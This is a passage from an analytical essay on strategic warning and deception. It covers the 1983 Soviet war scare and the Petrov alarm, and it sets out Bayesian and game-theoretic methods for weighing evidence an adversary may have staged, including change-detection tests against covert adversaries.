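From 7 to 11 November 1983 NATO held Able Archer, an annual exercise in which headquarters staff practised the release of nuclear weapons. Soviet planners had long expected a NATO attack to begin under cover of a large exercise, and they reacted more strongly than in earlier years. Soviet air units in East Germany and Poland went on alert, nearly all flights except intelligence missions stopped for about a week, and helicopters carried nuclear weapons from storage to the units that would use them. Some Soviet commanders may have come close to mistaking an exercise for preparations for war, the reverse of the mistake Israeli analysts made in 1973.

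The board believed that key Soviet leaders truly feared an American attack, but it could not tell how far VRYAN influenced the Politburo. Fischer (1997), in *A Cold War Conundrum*, a study published by the CIA, also thought the fear was probably genuine. Miles (2020), in *The War Scare That Wasn't*, drew on archives across the former Warsaw Pact and concluded instead that Project RYaN was "nowhere near operational" during Able Archer and that Soviet leaders never believed the exercise hid an attack. In 1981, the year he launched the project, Andropov privately told the head of the Stasi that the United States was preparing for war but was "not willing to start a war".

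The East German files support parts of both accounts. They show that the KGB created 300 posts for Project RYaN but had only about 50 officers in place in 1984. The project was expanding that summer, although according to the board the urgency was already fading. The last KGB chairman, Vadim Bakatin, remembered it as a stream of routine reports that no country planned to drop nuclear bombs in the next few days, which fits poorly with Gordievsky's account of constant alarm. Fischer has since written that the stark tone of the KGB cables had "mesmerized" most commentators, himself above all.

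On balance, the archives make it less likely that the project brought the world close to war in November 1983. But VRYAN's design was still flawed, because the model could not take evidence about American intentions into account, whether or not anyone in the Politburo read its output.

### How US analysts explained the war scare away

American analysts had to decide whether the Soviet fear was real or staged. In joint estimates of May and August 1984, the US agencies concluded that Soviet leaders did not see "a genuine danger of imminent conflict". They judged that the talk of war was propaganda, meant to discredit US policy and stir up opposition to new American missiles in Western Europe. Moscow was certainly campaigning against the missiles, so the deception hypothesis was reasonable. But the President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board thought that analysts defended it by explaining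 away facts that did not fit.

The May estimate gave each Soviet action its own purpose "sufficient to explain it", much as Aman had done with the Egyptian and Syrian build-ups in 1973. It argued that Moscow could not have expected an attack during Able Archer, because it had put only some air units on alert. The estimate did not mention that the United States had seen no force-wide Soviet alert since the Second World War, so the lack of one during Able Archer was weak evidence that Moscow expected no attack. When analysts had no information about a unit's readiness, they apparently assumed that it had not changed. In August they described new Warsaw Pact command posts as part of a one-time exercise, but the posts kept operating long after the exercise ended.

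The orders to KGB stations were harder to explain as propaganda because they were secret. Analysts suggested that the public campaign had "reverberated" inside the Soviet bureaucracy. Some American officials suspected that Moscow had meant the orders to leak. A 1985 estimate rejected that idea because a government that relies on leaks cannot control what its adversary learns or when.

Soviet sacrifices also provided evidence. In June 1984 William Casey, the director of the CIA, sent President Reagan his warning staff's list of unusual Soviet measures. The army had stopped supporting the harvest, and tractor factories had switched to making tanks. Casey argued that these steps were costly and therefore more credible than speeches. Robert McFarlane, the national security adviser, found it hard to believe that the Soviets feared an American attack, because he knew the idea was preposterous.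 But his knowledge of American intentions was poor evidence of what Soviet leaders believed.

The board had information in 1990 that the analysts of 1984 lacked, and if Miles is right, those analysts were closer to the truth than the board thought. The board's criticism of their method still holds, because they expressed strong confidence about what Soviet leaders believed while admitting in the same document that they had inadequate information about it.

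### Two weights for each scenario

As a remedy, the board proposed setting out each major explanation as a full scenario and giving it two weights: the probability that it is true, and the risk to the United States if leaders wrongly reject it. The three scenarios it suggested for the war scare were propaganda, genuine fear, and a power struggle in the Kremlin in which some factions found it useful to exaggerate the American threat.

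The board did not give a formula for combining the weights, but the simplest way is to multiply them. The numbers here are invented.

| Scenario | Probability | Cost of wrongly rejecting it | Probability × cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Propaganda | 60% | 5 | 3 |
| Power struggle | 20% | 10 | 2 |
| Genuine fear | 20% | 100 | 20 |

An honest estimate would still give propaganda the highest probability. But genuine fear deserves the most attention, because a frightened adversary might strike first if it misread an exercise, while overlooking a propaganda campaign would do mostly political harm. Fear would stay at the top of the ranking until its probability fell to about 3%.

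A scenario that would do enough harm will outrank the others however unlikely it is, and an adversary can exploit this. If Moscow was only pretending to be afraid, it wanted Washington to take the fear seriously and delay the missiles. Leaders can guard against this by separately estimating the loss each precaution would itself cause. Suppose that toning down an exercise causes a loss of 2 but removes four-fifths of the expected loss of 20, which lowers the total to 4 + 2 = 6. Delaying the missiles might remove nine-tenths of the expected loss but cause a loss of 30, for a total of 32, which is worse than doing nothing. On these figures, Washington should have toned down the exercise and deployed the missiles anyway.

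In November 1983, Leonard Perroots, a senior US Air Force intelligence officer in Europe, learned that Soviet air units had raised their readiness and recommended that American forces not respond in kind. The President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board called the decision "fortuitous, if ill-informed" because nobody had told him that Soviet leaders might be afraid.

Listing alternatives would not have been enough. Deep in the May 1984 estimate, analysts conceded that the war talk might reflect real worry, but they did not tell readers the consequences of being wrong about that. The board also said it was not asking for rival teams or more dissenting opinions, so its proposal differed from the unit Israel created after 1973 to argue against the prevailing view. It endorsed an earlier panel's advice to list future events that would change the estimate, so that analysts would know in advance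 when to revise it.

### The missile alarms of 1979 and 1983

On 9 November 1979, screens at the North American air defence headquarters in Colorado and at other US command posts showed a massive Soviet missile attack. Data from a training scenario had entered the live warning system. Fighters took off, as did the president's emergency command aircraft, though the president was not aboard. Officers checked with the satellite and radar stations, which had detected no launches, and within about six minutes they concluded that there was no attack.

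On 26 September 1983 a Soviet satellite system reported that the United States had launched one missile, and then four more. Sunlight reflecting off high clouds probably caused the false reports. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, told his superiors that the alarm was false. According to Physics Today's *Nuclear false alarm*, his main reason was that he expected a real American attack to begin with a barrage, not five missiles. He also distrusted the satellite system, and ground radar showed nothing unusual. A strong assumption about how wars start helped him avoid automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking.

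An example with invented numbers shows why the assumption was useful. Suppose the chance of an American attack that night was 1 in 100,000, a real first strike would show up as only five missiles 1 time in 100, and the new satellites produced a false alarm of that size on 1 night in 1,000. The alarm is then 10 times as likely during an attack as without one (a likelihood ratio of 10), so it raises the chance of an attack to only about 1 in 10,000.

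Suppose the screen had shown hundreds of missiles. If such an alarm would appear in 90% of real attacks but on only 1 quiet night in 100,000, the likelihood ratio is 90,000 and the chance of an attack is close to even. Even an officer with Petrov's assumptions should have taken that alarm very seriously.

The 1979 alarm showed a massive attack. The people who wrote the training scenario had designed it to look like the attack everyone expected, so Petrov's main argument would not have helped the officers recognize the alarm as false. They needed evidence from sensors that did not depend on the faulty display.

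Petrov's radar evidence was of this kind, but its value depended on timing. Until real missiles would have come within range, the absence of radar detections was no more informative than the absence of warnings from Israel's unused listening devices in 1973. A few minutes later, it was nearly conclusive evidence that no missiles were coming.

Popular accounts probably overstate Petrov's role when they say he prevented a nuclear war. The system passed such alarms up the chain of command automatically, and officers at several higher levels would have assessed this one. Soviet forces were also organised mainly to retaliate after nuclear explosions on Soviet territory, so a satellite report alone was unlikely to trigger a launch. Petrov's judgement was still sound on the evidence he had.

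### Why Petrov's assumption worked and VRYAN's did not

Petrov and the designers of VRYAN both relied on strong assumptions about how the United States would behave. Petrov could check his, because in a real attack many more launches should appear and the radars should detect the first missiles within minutes. VRYAN's designers named no observation that would count against their assumptions. The US analysts who saw only propaganda had a similar problem, because they could find a separate innocent explanation for almost anything the Soviet military did.

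Soviet radars would also have quickly revealed a mistake by Petrov. By the board's figures, they gave about 13 minutes' warning of missiles launched from the United States, compared with about 30 minutes once satellites covered the launch sites. If he had wrongly dismissed a real attack, his superiors would have lost about 17 minutes of warning but still had about 13. That loss would have been serious, but a mistaken belief about an adversary's intentions can last for years, as the concept did in Israel.

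His assumption had a weakness too. Soviet leaders feared that the Pershing II missiles due in West Germany later that year would allow a small, sudden strike on their command centres near Moscow, with about eight minutes' warning. (The missile's range was too short to reach Moscow.) Such an attack might have begun with only a few launches. Expecting a barrage was a good defence against false alarms from a faulty satellite, but an enemy who knew that Soviet officers dismissed warnings of small attacks could have started with a small attack.

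## Theory: how to weigh evidence an adversary may have staged

Any rule for weighing evidence shares the weakness in Petrov's assumption to some degree, because an adversary who learns which signs an observer trusts can fake or hide them. Psychologists, statisticians and game theorists have proposed ways to limit the damage.

### Why deceivers confirm what the target already believes

Richards Heuer, a CIA veteran, wrote the standard account of the psychology of deception, *Strategic Deception and Counterdeception* (1981), which argues that reinforcing a target's belief is far easier than changing it. Reports arrive a few at a time, so no single one seems strong enough to overturn the existing picture, and analysts rarely go back over all of them together. This habit also protects the deceiver from leaks, because the target explains away true reports that get through. During the Second World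 War, the British tried to discredit one of the German agents they controlled so that Germany would trust the others more. The Germans kept believing in his loyalty, however blatantly he behaved.

Even someone who reasons perfectly is easier to reassure than to alarm. A person who puts the chance of an attack at 5% needs evidence with a likelihood ratio of 19 before an attack looks as likely as not. A deceiver who wants to keep that person calm only has to offset the true signs that leak out. If those signs have a combined likelihood ratio of 10, they raise the estimate to 34%, and one planted report with a ratio of 1/5 brings it back below 10%.

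Heuer found support in Barton Whaley's study of 68 cases of strategic surprise or deception between 1914 and 1968. Deception succeeded in 91% of the cases where someone tried it, and 79% of the cases exploited what the target already believed. The victim received some warning every time. The success rate is probably too high because historians prefer to write about deceptions that worked, a bias Heuer recognised.

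Being more suspicious may not help. Whaley found ten cases in which detailed plans for an attack reached the enemy beforehand. The victims believed all five of the forged plans and rejected four of the five genuine ones as forgeries. Ten cases are very few, but Heuer's theory explains the pattern. A forger writes a plan to match the target's expectations, while a real plan for a surprise attack contradicts them, so an analyst on the lookout for deception tends to reject the genuine plan. In November 1977, four years after Egypt's surprise attack, Israeli military intelligence judged that President Sadat's offer to visit Jerusalem was probably cover for another attack. Sadat came, and the two countries later made peace.

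### Analysis of Competing Hypotheses

Heuer's remedy was to make analysts compare each item of evidence with several hypotheses at once. The procedure, Analysis of Competing Hypotheses (ACH), has eight steps, which Valtorta, Huhns and colleagues (2005), in *Extending Heuer’s Analysis of Competing Hypotheses Method to Support Complex Decision Analysis*, compared with a full probability model:

1. List the possible hypotheses.
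2. List the important evidence and arguments for and against each.
3. Draw up a table with hypotheses across the top and evidence down the side, and judge how well each item separates the hypotheses.
4. Reconsider the hypotheses, and delete evidence that does not separate them.
5. Draw tentative conclusions by trying to disprove hypotheses, not to prove them.
6. Check how far the conclusion depends on a few items, and what would follow if those were wrong or misleading.
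7. Report how likely all the hypotheses are, not just the leading one.
8. Name future events that would show things taking a different course.

An ACH table shows which evidence fits every hypothesis. In 1973, an analyst who considered only the possibility of an exercise would have counted Egyptian troops on the canal as confirmation. In the table, the troops fit "exercise" and "attack" equally well, so they favour neither. In step 5, analysts prefer the hypothesis with the least evidence against it, because any amount of evidence can fit both a false hypothesis and its rivals.

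ACH would have weaknesses against a deceiver even if analysts followed it perfectly. Pope, Jøsang and McAnally, in *Formal Methods of Countering Deception and Misperception in Intelligence Analysis*, point out that trying to disprove hypotheses, as ACH does, suits science because nature does not plant evidence. A deceiver plants evidence against the true hypothesis, which may then have the most evidence against it.

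They also object to deleting weak evidence in step 4. A deceiver concentrates on the strongest indicators and cannot control everything else. Suppose a planted report makes an attack look five times less likely, while six weak, independent signs are each 1.4 times as likely before an attack as in peacetime. Together, the six signs are 1.4^6, or about 7.5, times as likely before an attack, which outweighs the report. An analyst who had deleted them would be left with only the planted evidence.

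Discarding weak evidence can mislead people even without an adversary. *Belief formation and the persistence of biased beliefs* (2023) considers theories for which the supporting evidence is rare but strong and the contrary evidence is frequent but weak. People who ignore weak evidence to save effort will see mostly confirmation, whether or not the theory is true. Processing weak evidence takes a computer little effort, so a warning aid should keep the weak items and add them up, provided they are independent.

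### Adding deception to the table

In *Midway Revisited*, Stech and Elsässer (2004) adapted ACH to deal with deception, calling their version ACH-CD, for "counter-deception". Analysts include deception among the hypotheses from the start. For each item of evidence, they also estimate both parts of the likelihood ratio, which are the probability of the evidence if a hypothesis is true, P(E|H), and if it is false, P(E|not H). Stech and Elsässer think ordinary ACH makes it easy to judge a hypothesis's probability directly from the evidence and overlook P(E|not H).

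Their example is krypton gas, detected in a Middle Eastern country. They treat krypton as a by-product of uranium enrichment, so finding it seems to reveal a nuclear weapons programme. (Krypton is better known as a sign of spent-fuel reprocessing, but the logic is the same.) But engineers also use krypton to find pipeline leaks, and an oil-producing country has many pipelines. If the chance of detecting the gas is 90% with a weapons programme and 60% without one, the likelihood ratio is only 1.5, and detection raises a prior of 10% to just 14%. The government might even release krypton on purpose, as a cheap way to make its neighbours think it has a bomb programme.

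Given both probabilities, a program can rank possible observations by likelihood ratio. Observations with extreme ratios are the ones a deceiver most needs to hide or would most like to fake, so intelligence collectors can use them to decide where to look. Those with ratios near 1 are not worth much effort.

The absence of expected evidence often ranks high on such a list. Heuer advised analysts to ask what a suspected plan would make visible, how likely they would be to see it, and what follows if they do not. McNaught tested computer models that link probabilities in a network and found that including such negative evidence improved performance (*Detecting Deception Within a Probabilistic Modelling Framework*, 2011).

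Missing evidence mattered before the Battle of Midway in June 1942. Japan planned to seize the island and hoped to surprise the US fleet. American codebreakers had worked out most of the plan, and US carriers waited in ambush while fake radio traffic made them appear to be in the South Pacific. Japanese intelligence heard that traffic but sighted no American carriers there after 17 May.

Stech and Elsässer gave an American ambush a prior probability of 9%, and gave 70% to Japan's assumption that the Americans would be surprised and then sail out to fight. When they entered the evidence Japan had by 3 June, the day before the battle, the probability of an ambush rose to 98%. This shows the method can reach the right answer, but it is not a fair test, because they chose the probabilities about sixty years later, knowing who had won.

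Their simple counts of the same evidence give weaker results. In the ordinary ACH table, the incorrect hypothesis that the Americans would not respond at all had the least evidence against it, with 6 items compared with 7 for an ambush and 9 for Japan's assumption. In the ACH-CD table, an ambush had the least against it, but only by 7 items to 8. The near-certainty therefore came from the weights on the evidence, which are the hardest part to judge without hindsight.

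Analysts cannot tell from one bad report whether an adversary is coordinating a deception. A camera may miss a tank because of fog or because the enemy laid smoke, and an informant may lie for money or on the enemy's orders. Stech and Elsässer call isolated failures "local" and coordinated ones "global". Local errors vary from one sensor to the next, but a coordinated deception has to present the same false picture everywhere, so analysts can look for suspicious consistency across time and sources. They must first check that the sources are separate, because reports that pass through different intermediaries may all have started with the same person.

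An ordinary ACH table cannot represent this coordination because it treats the items of evidence as independent once the hypothesis is known. Valtorta and colleagues call this a "particularly serious issue" for rumours and deception. They add a variable, such as the adversary's deception plan, between the hypothesis and the evidence.

### Five reassuring reports

A small example with invented numbers shows how much that variable can change the answer. Suppose the chance of an attack is 5% and an intelligence service receives a report that the adversary's army is standing down. The report would appear with probability 0.8 if no attack is planned and 0.2 if the adversary is preparing an attack openly. An attacker who uses deception arranges for the report to appear with probability 0.9, and 70% of attackers use deception.

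| What the adversary is doing | Prior | Chance of one such report | Chance of five |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planning no attack | 95% | 0.8 | 0.328 |
| Planning an open attack | 1.5% | 0.2 | 0.0003 |
| Planning an attack with deception | 3.5% | 0.9 | 0.590 |

An aid that ignores deception uses 0.2 for every attacker:

P(attack | one report) = (0.05 × 0.2) / (0.05 × 0.2 + 0.95 × 0.8) = 0.010 / 0.770 = 1.3%

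An aid that models deception first averages over the two kinds of attacker, which gives 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.69:

P(attack | one report) = (0.05 × 0.69) / (0.05 × 0.69 + 0.95 × 0.8) = 0.0345 / 0.7945 = 4.3%

With five such reports, the two aids disagree completely. For the aid that ignores deception, each report divides the odds of an attack by four. Five of them turn odds of 1 to 19 into 1 to 19,456, a probability of about 0.005%. For the other aid, the chance of five reports before an attack is 0.7 × 0.9^5 + 0.3 × 0.2^5 = 0.413, against 0.328 in peacetime:

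P(attack | five reports) = (0.05 × 0.413) / (0.05 × 0.413 + 0.95 × 0.328) = 6.2%

The first report lowers this aid's estimate because it nearly rules out an open attack. Each later report raises the estimate slightly, because a deceiver is a little more likely to produce such reports than a peaceful army is.

The calculation assumes that the reports are independent within each row of the table. They are not independent given only that an attack is coming, because the first report makes it more likely that the attacker is a deceiver, which makes a second report more likely. Ignoring this and using the average of 0.69 five times would give 2.5% instead of 6.2%. If all five reports came from a single broadcast, they would count as one and the answer would be 4.3%.

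The rise to 6.2% also depends on the deceiver being more consistent than a peaceful army. If the deceiver's chance of producing each reassuring report were only 0.7, five reports would lower the estimate to 1.9%. A more robust result is that the aid never assigns near-certainty to peace. Even if only 1 attacker in 100 used deception, five reports would leave a 0.1% chance of attack, nearly 20 times the figure from the aid that ignores deception. The 0.2 for an open attacker already allows for isolated mistakes, but five in a row would happen only about once in 3,000 times, whereas a single deception plan can produce all five.

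The same effect appears outside intelligence work. *Too good to be true* (Gunn, Chapeau-Blondeau and colleagues, 2016) studied archaeological finds, legal evidence and the tests cryptographers use to find prime numbers. It showed that even a small chance of a failure affecting all the evidence makes high confidence very hard to reach, and that unanimous evidence can reduce confidence. In the army example, four reassuring reports and one alarming one would put the chance of an attack at 2.9%, lower than after five reassuring reports.

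### Can a deception hypothesis explain everything?

This reasoning could justify almost any suspicion. Heuer warned that once analysts assume deception, the hypothesis is "almost immune to disconfirmation", citing the CIA's long dispute over whether the Soviet defector Yuri Nosenko was genuine. Deception also appeals as an explanation because it makes the adversary's behaviour look orderly, when the real cause may be a blunder or a misunderstood instruction. And both agreement and conflict in the evidence can raise suspicion, since Gunn and colleagues give reasons to distrust evidence that agrees too well, while Pope and colleagues treat strong disagreement between items as a possible sign of deception.

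Under any one hypothesis, the probabilities of all possible observations must add up to 1. If a deceptive attacker produces a reassuring report 90% of the time, an alarming one can have a probability of only 10%. An analyst who claims that deception made both reports 90% likely has made an arithmetic mistake. A vaguer hypothesis might give each report a probability of 50%. After five reassuring reports, that hypothesis would put the chance of an attack at only 0.35%, because those reports were much more likely under peace.

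For the same reason, analysts need to decide in advance which channels to assume the adversary controls. If it controls all of them, the evidence should agree unusually well, but if it controls only some, those channels should conflict with the others. An analyst who chooses between these assumptions after seeing the evidence can treat either agreement or conflict as a sign of deception.

Each separate assumption that a deception hypothesis requires should also lower its prior. In the example, an attack with deception had a prior of only 3.5% because it required both an attack and a decision to deceive. If the explanation also requires the adversary to have secretly recruited a trusted agent, and the chance of that is 1 in 10, the prior falls to 0.35%. But the prior should not fall this way for assumptions that are likely to be true together. Before the Normandy landings of 1944, the Allies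 used dummy aircraft, false radio messages and an imaginary army to make Germany expect an attack at Calais. Anyone planning such a deception would probably have used several of these methods together, so an analyst should not have treated each as another unlikely coincidence.

Staging evidence can also harm the adversary. A false press statement does almost no harm, but sending bridging equipment away from a river that the army must soon cross could ruin the attack. The more a supposed deception would harm the adversary's own plan, the lower its prior probability should be.

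Finally, the hypothesis should predict something that analysts can check. The British wartime scientist R. V. Jones recommended operational "experiments", actions that force the enemy to reveal more. Stech and Elsässer suggest that Japan could have pretended to advance towards New Guinea or Australia in late May 1942. If the American carriers had been in the South Pacific, they would probably have reacted. American codebreakers ran an experiment of this kind the same month by having Midway announce by radio that it was short of fresh water. A Japanese message soon reported that "AF" was short of water, which confirmed that AF meant Midway.

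### When the adversary knows the weights

The army example treated the deceiver's 0.9 as fixed, but a real adversary can choose it. An attacker who knew how the aid worked would avoid looking too peaceful and would match the peacetime figure of 0.8. Further reports would then not distinguish a deceptive attack from peace, and the estimate would settle at about 3.6%. The attacker could not lower it to 0.005%, but would not need to, since few governments would mobilise over a 3.6% chance.

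Economists study this problem with signalling games, in which a sender who knows something chooses a message and a receiver decides how to act on it. If the sender loses nothing by sending a message, an attacker can send whatever a peaceful state would, so the message has a likelihood ratio of 1 and the receiver should ignore it. A costly signal can still be useful evidence. Suppose surprise is worth 10 to an attacker. The attacker loses only 0.1 by announcing leave for its troops, so it will fake that signal. It loses 15 by moving its bridging equipment far from the border, because it has to give up the attack, so it will not do that. A peaceful state loses only 1 by moving the equipment and will do so if it gains more than 1 from being trusted.

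Lies that are easy to tell still work in practice. *Lying for Strategic Advantage* explains this by assuming that some players do not reason fully about the other side's incentives. A warning aid with fixed weights has the same limitation, and its users may not notice. *Toward a Research Agenda in Adversarial Reasoning* (Kott and Ownby, 2015) describes CADET, a planning program for US Army ground operations. Nine officers graded battle plans without knowing which came from CADET and which from humans, and gave CADET's plans an average of 4.2 out of 10 and the human plans 4.4. The officers never felt that CADET's plans paid too little attention to the enemy, although the program did not reason explicitly about deception.

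#### Lie detectors

Pawlick, Colbert and Zhu (2018), in *Modeling and Analysis of Leaky Deception using Signaling Games with Evidence*, gave the receiver an imperfect lie detector in a game where lying carries no direct penalty. They found that when the receiver's prior is strong enough, the best choice is to ignore both the message and the detector. Whether a prior is strong enough depends on the stakes. If a detector catches 90% of lies but also flags 30% of true statements, its alarm has a likelihood ratio of 3, which raises a 5% chance of attack to 14%. If a missed attack and a false alarm were equally bad, the receiver should still do nothing. If a missed attack were 20 times worse, the receiver should act on the alarm even though an attack remains unlikely.

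The detector also changes how often senders lie. When both errors matter equally, detectors that miss few lies but raise more false alarms lead senders to tell the truth at least half the time, over the range of priors where the game has a single solution. Cautious detectors, which raise few false alarms but miss more lies, have the opposite effect. But in numerical experiments, the receiver did best when the two error rates were equal. These results may not carry over to strategic warning, because the model assumes that every sender wants the receiver to be wrong. That assumption suits the paper's main application, in which a company disguises decoy computers to trap hackers, but a country that plans no attack usually wants others to know it.

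#### Feints

A signal can take a lot of resources to send and still be deceptive. Hendricks and McAfee's *Feints* models an attacker who divides resources between a real attack and misdirection while the defender watches. If the defender sees little, the attacker always puts more into the real attack. If the defender sees a lot, small feints do not work, so when the attacker feints, it puts more than half of its resources into the feint. It does this only some of the time, because a defender who learned to expect a feint would not be fooled.

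Hendricks and McAfee use the Allied deception before the Normandy landing as their example. The Allies dropped more bombs on Calais than on Normandy, which took a lot of resources but was worth it because a failed landing would have been far worse. A decision aid should therefore compare the resources a signal requires with what the adversary would gain by deceiving. Better surveillance may make feints rarer, but the remaining ones could be large enough to look like the main attack.

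#### Saving the lie for the right moment

A deceiver also has to decide when to lie. Axelrod (1979), in *The rational timing of surprise*, considered resources that an adversary may lose by using them, such as double agents, cracked codes and sudden changes in military routine. An adversary can gain more by saving such a resource for a more important occasion.

Suppose a state controls a double agent. A successful lie would gain the state 1 in nine years out of ten and 100 in the other. Each year there is also a 10% chance that the enemy discovers the agent anyway. Waiting for a high-stakes year is worth about 47 on average, far more than the 1 gained by lying sooner, so the state should have the agent tell the truth through every minor crisis. A decision aid that rated the agent by past accuracy would give its highest rating just before the most damaging lie. Axelrod concluded that leaders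 may be overconfident about predicting an opponent just when the stakes become large, and that better observation technology might increase the scope for surprise.

In *The Timing of Cyber Conflict*, Axelrod and Iliev later studied when to use a secret weakness in a computer system. An adversary who found such a weakness in a warning aid would have the same reason to save it for a war, so testing the aid in ordinary years would not reveal the problem.

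Designers can limit the damage by capping how far any one source can lower the aid's estimate of the chance of attack. If there is at least a 1% chance that an attacker controls a source and will use it to send reassurance, the probability of receiving that reassurance before an attack is at least 0.01. The likelihood ratio of the reassurance (attack versus no attack) therefore cannot fall below 0.01, however good the source's record. A single cap should cover all the channels that one adversary could control together, because otherwise five compromised sources could still make an attack look almost impossible.

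### Mimicry, obfuscation and misdirection

*Analytic Abduction* (Pareschi, 2026) distinguishes three ways cyberattackers can exploit an analyst's search for an explanation. In mimicry, they copy the habits of another known group so that the defender blames that group. In obfuscation, they make sure that no explanation clearly fits, so the defender keeps waiting. In "misdirection by overcommitment", they supply evidence for a wrong explanation that the defender is already inclined to accept. Egypt did this in 1973 when it disguised its war preparations as an exercise.

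Pareschi's defence is to delay a conclusion until one explanation scores above a threshold and leads any incompatible rival by a set margin. In a worked example about a disease outbreak, the threshold is 0.70 and the required lead is 0.093. The best explanation scores 0.834 and its closest rival 0.783, so the system withholds a conclusion and lists the plausible explanations, the evidence that would separate them, and the measures that make sense under all of them. A warning aid that could not distinguish an exercise from an attack could similarly recommend more satellite coverage and higher readiness at the border, but hold off on recommending full mobilisation until more evidence came in.

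This helps against misdirection but leaves room for obfuscation, because an attacker can keep the evidence ambiguous until it is too late. Pareschi accepts that no method can fully protect against an adversary who understands it. After the Soviet war scare, the President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board proposed weighing each possibility by the harm of wrongly rejecting it, which would at least let leaders act before the ambiguity ends.

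Pareschi's system also checks whether familiar actions appear in an unfamiliar combination. That could help with strategic warning, where an exercise, a call-up and an evacuation of families may each have innocent precedents but have never happened together. The system's initial scores measure how closely descriptions of the evidence resemble descriptions of known tactics, and experts then adjust them. This is a weakness because an adversary can create that resemblance through mimicry, and because resemblance leaves out P(E|not H), the number that mattered in the krypton example. Pareschi demonstrates the system on constructed cases, so its performance against a real deceiver is unknown.

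### Does AI favour the deceiver?

In *Military Deception*, Geist and Blumenthal (2019) argue that AI will help those who hide more than those who search. A hider knows the truth about its own forces and can collect complete data on them, while a searcher has to learn from incomplete data, some of which the hider has falsified. Machine learning can also improve fakes automatically when one program produces them, another tries to detect them, and each learns from the other. Geist and Blumenthal imagine "fog of war machines" that plan decoys, false radio traffic and the placement of real equipment so that neither people nor computers can make sense of the scene.

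Software that detects fakes needs genuine examples for comparison. An adversary can spoil those examples by adding signs of fakery to its real signals. Combining readings from many sensors does not automatically solve the problem, because any method of combining them depends on assumptions, and wrong assumptions will mislead even a very intelligent system.

Generative AI has improved greatly since 2019, which strengthens the part of the argument about faking. But strategic deception succeeded in nine out of ten of Whaley's cases, long before modern AI, so there was little room for it to become more successful. AI may matter more by reducing the effort deception takes, so that it can be used all the time. Geist and Blumenthal note that commanders have often hesitated to divert effort to deception from direct action against the enemy.

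AI helps with some kinds of deception much more than others. It can write a thousand false messages for almost nothing, but it cannot move an armoured division or supply it with fuel. A warning aid should therefore discount documents, images and intercepted conversations faster than physical preparations that several independent sensors have observed. Keeping the detector secret also matters, because a deceiver needs access to it or a close copy to train fakes against it. An agency that builds its warning aid on a widely available model gives the adversary much of what is needed to train those fakes.

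## Detecting that assumptions have failed, and attacks on the detectors

Bayes' rule compares only the hypotheses on an analyst's list. If the true one is missing, or the model behind the likelihoods is out of date, the rule still returns probabilities that add up to 1 and can look normal. Statisticians and engineers have therefore developed separate checks of whether a model still fits the world. A warning aid can use such a check to detect that a fixed assumption has failed, but an adversary who knows the check can try to get around it.

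### When the data surprise the model

A prior-data conflict exists when the prior puts most of its weight on values that the data make implausible. *On one-sample Bayesian tests for the mean* (2019) gives this definition and a test based on the work of the statisticians Evans and Moshonov. The test starts from what the model predicted before anyone saw the data. *Weakly informative priors and prior-data conflict checking for likelihood-free inference* (2022) writes that prediction, for a summary t such as an average, as

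p(t) = ∫ p(t | θ) p(θ) dθ

where θ is the unknown quantity and p(θ) is its prior. The test then finds the probability, under this prediction, of a result at least as unlikely as the one observed:

P( p(T) ≤ p(t observed) )

A very small value means that the prior and the data conflict.

Suppose an aid tracks military trains, and its prior for the true daily excess over the seasonal norm is a bell curve centred on 0 with a standard deviation of 0.5. Daily counts vary with a standard deviation of 2, so an average over 16 days has a standard error of 2/√16 = 0.5. The model predicts an average near 0, with a standard deviation of √(0.5² + 0.5²) = 0.71. If the observed average is 2.1, the test gives a p-value of 0.003.

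Without the test, the aid would combine the prior and the data. They are equally precise here, so it would estimate an excess of 1.05 trains, with a 95% range from 0.36 to 1.74. That range excludes both the prior's best guess of 0 and the observed 2.1. It is also narrower than the range from the prior or the data alone, so the aid would report less uncertainty even though its assumption had failed.

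The test has to use the prediction made before the data arrived. If the aid first updates its model on the 16 days of data and then tests whether those same days are surprising, the result in this example is 0.09, which few people would investigate. *Robust Bayesian methods using amortized simulation-based inference* (2025) adds that values from this kind of test are hard to interpret, because they may not follow a known distribution even when the model is correct.

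*Elicitation, measuring bias, checking for prior-data conflict* (2017) proposes replacing the prior with a weaker one when a conflict appears. Widening the prior's standard deviation from 0.5 to 2 raises the test value to 0.31 and the estimate to 1.98 trains. *Using prior expansions for prior-data conflict checking* (2019) describes a hierarchy of priors, prepared in advance, which the analyst moves up until the conflict disappears. It also notes that a conflict sometimes needs no response because there are enough data to outweigh the prior. Preparing the hierarchy early would be useful in warning work, since analysts who pick a new prior during a crisis can pick one that preserves their old conclusion.

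Testing for conflict between a prior and the data is useless with the weakest priors. With a uniform prior, the test in *Elicitation* always gives 1, whatever the data.

An assumption must also predict something observable before anyone can test it. Aman's belief that Egypt would wait for long-range bombers before attacking did not imply any particular number of guns on the canal. A test will also find nothing wrong if the adversary behaves as the assumption predicts. Hamas's rocket fire before October 2023 would not have contradicted the assumption that it was deterred. Its training might have, but only if somebody had first written down how often a deterred group would rehearse an invasion.

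### Adding up small departures

Conflict tests suit a batch of data. For a stream of daily readings, engineers use the cumulative sum, or CUSUM, which E. S. Page proposed in the 1950s:

S = max(0, S + x − k), with an alarm when S reaches h

Here x is the day's reading, measured in standard deviations above the baseline. The allowance k is the departure that the rule tolerates each day, and h is the alarm threshold. Departures too small to matter alone add up in S, while ordinary days lower S towards zero.

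With k = 0.5, the rule is a form of Bayesian reasoning. If readings follow a bell curve, x − 0.5 is the logarithm of the likelihood ratio for a rise of one standard deviation against no change. An alarm at h = 4 means the readings since some past day are about 55 (e⁴) times as likely if such a rise began that day as if nothing had changed.

Without the floor at zero, an adversary could delay an alarm by staying quiet beforehand. A year of quiet would drive S far below zero, and later evidence would have to raise it back to zero and then up to the threshold before an alarm could sound.

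Among all rules that run for at least γ days on average between false alarms, CUSUM has the shortest worst-case average delay, a classical result recounted in *Quickest Change Detection in Discrete-Time in Presence of a Covert Adversary* (Ramtin, Nain and Towsley, 2026). For large γ, that delay is about log γ / D, where D measures how different the readings become after the change. For a rise of one standard deviation, D is 0.5, so cutting false alarms from one a year to one in ten years adds only about 4.6 days to the delay.

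That result assumes a change that does not depend on γ. Ramtin and colleagues consider an adversary who knows γ and makes the change smaller as γ increases. The delay can then grow in proportion to γ, so a tenfold cut in false alarms gives the adversary roughly ten times as long before detection. *Quickest Change Detection in Continuous-Time in Presence of a Covert Adversary* (2025) studies the same problem for continuous readings.

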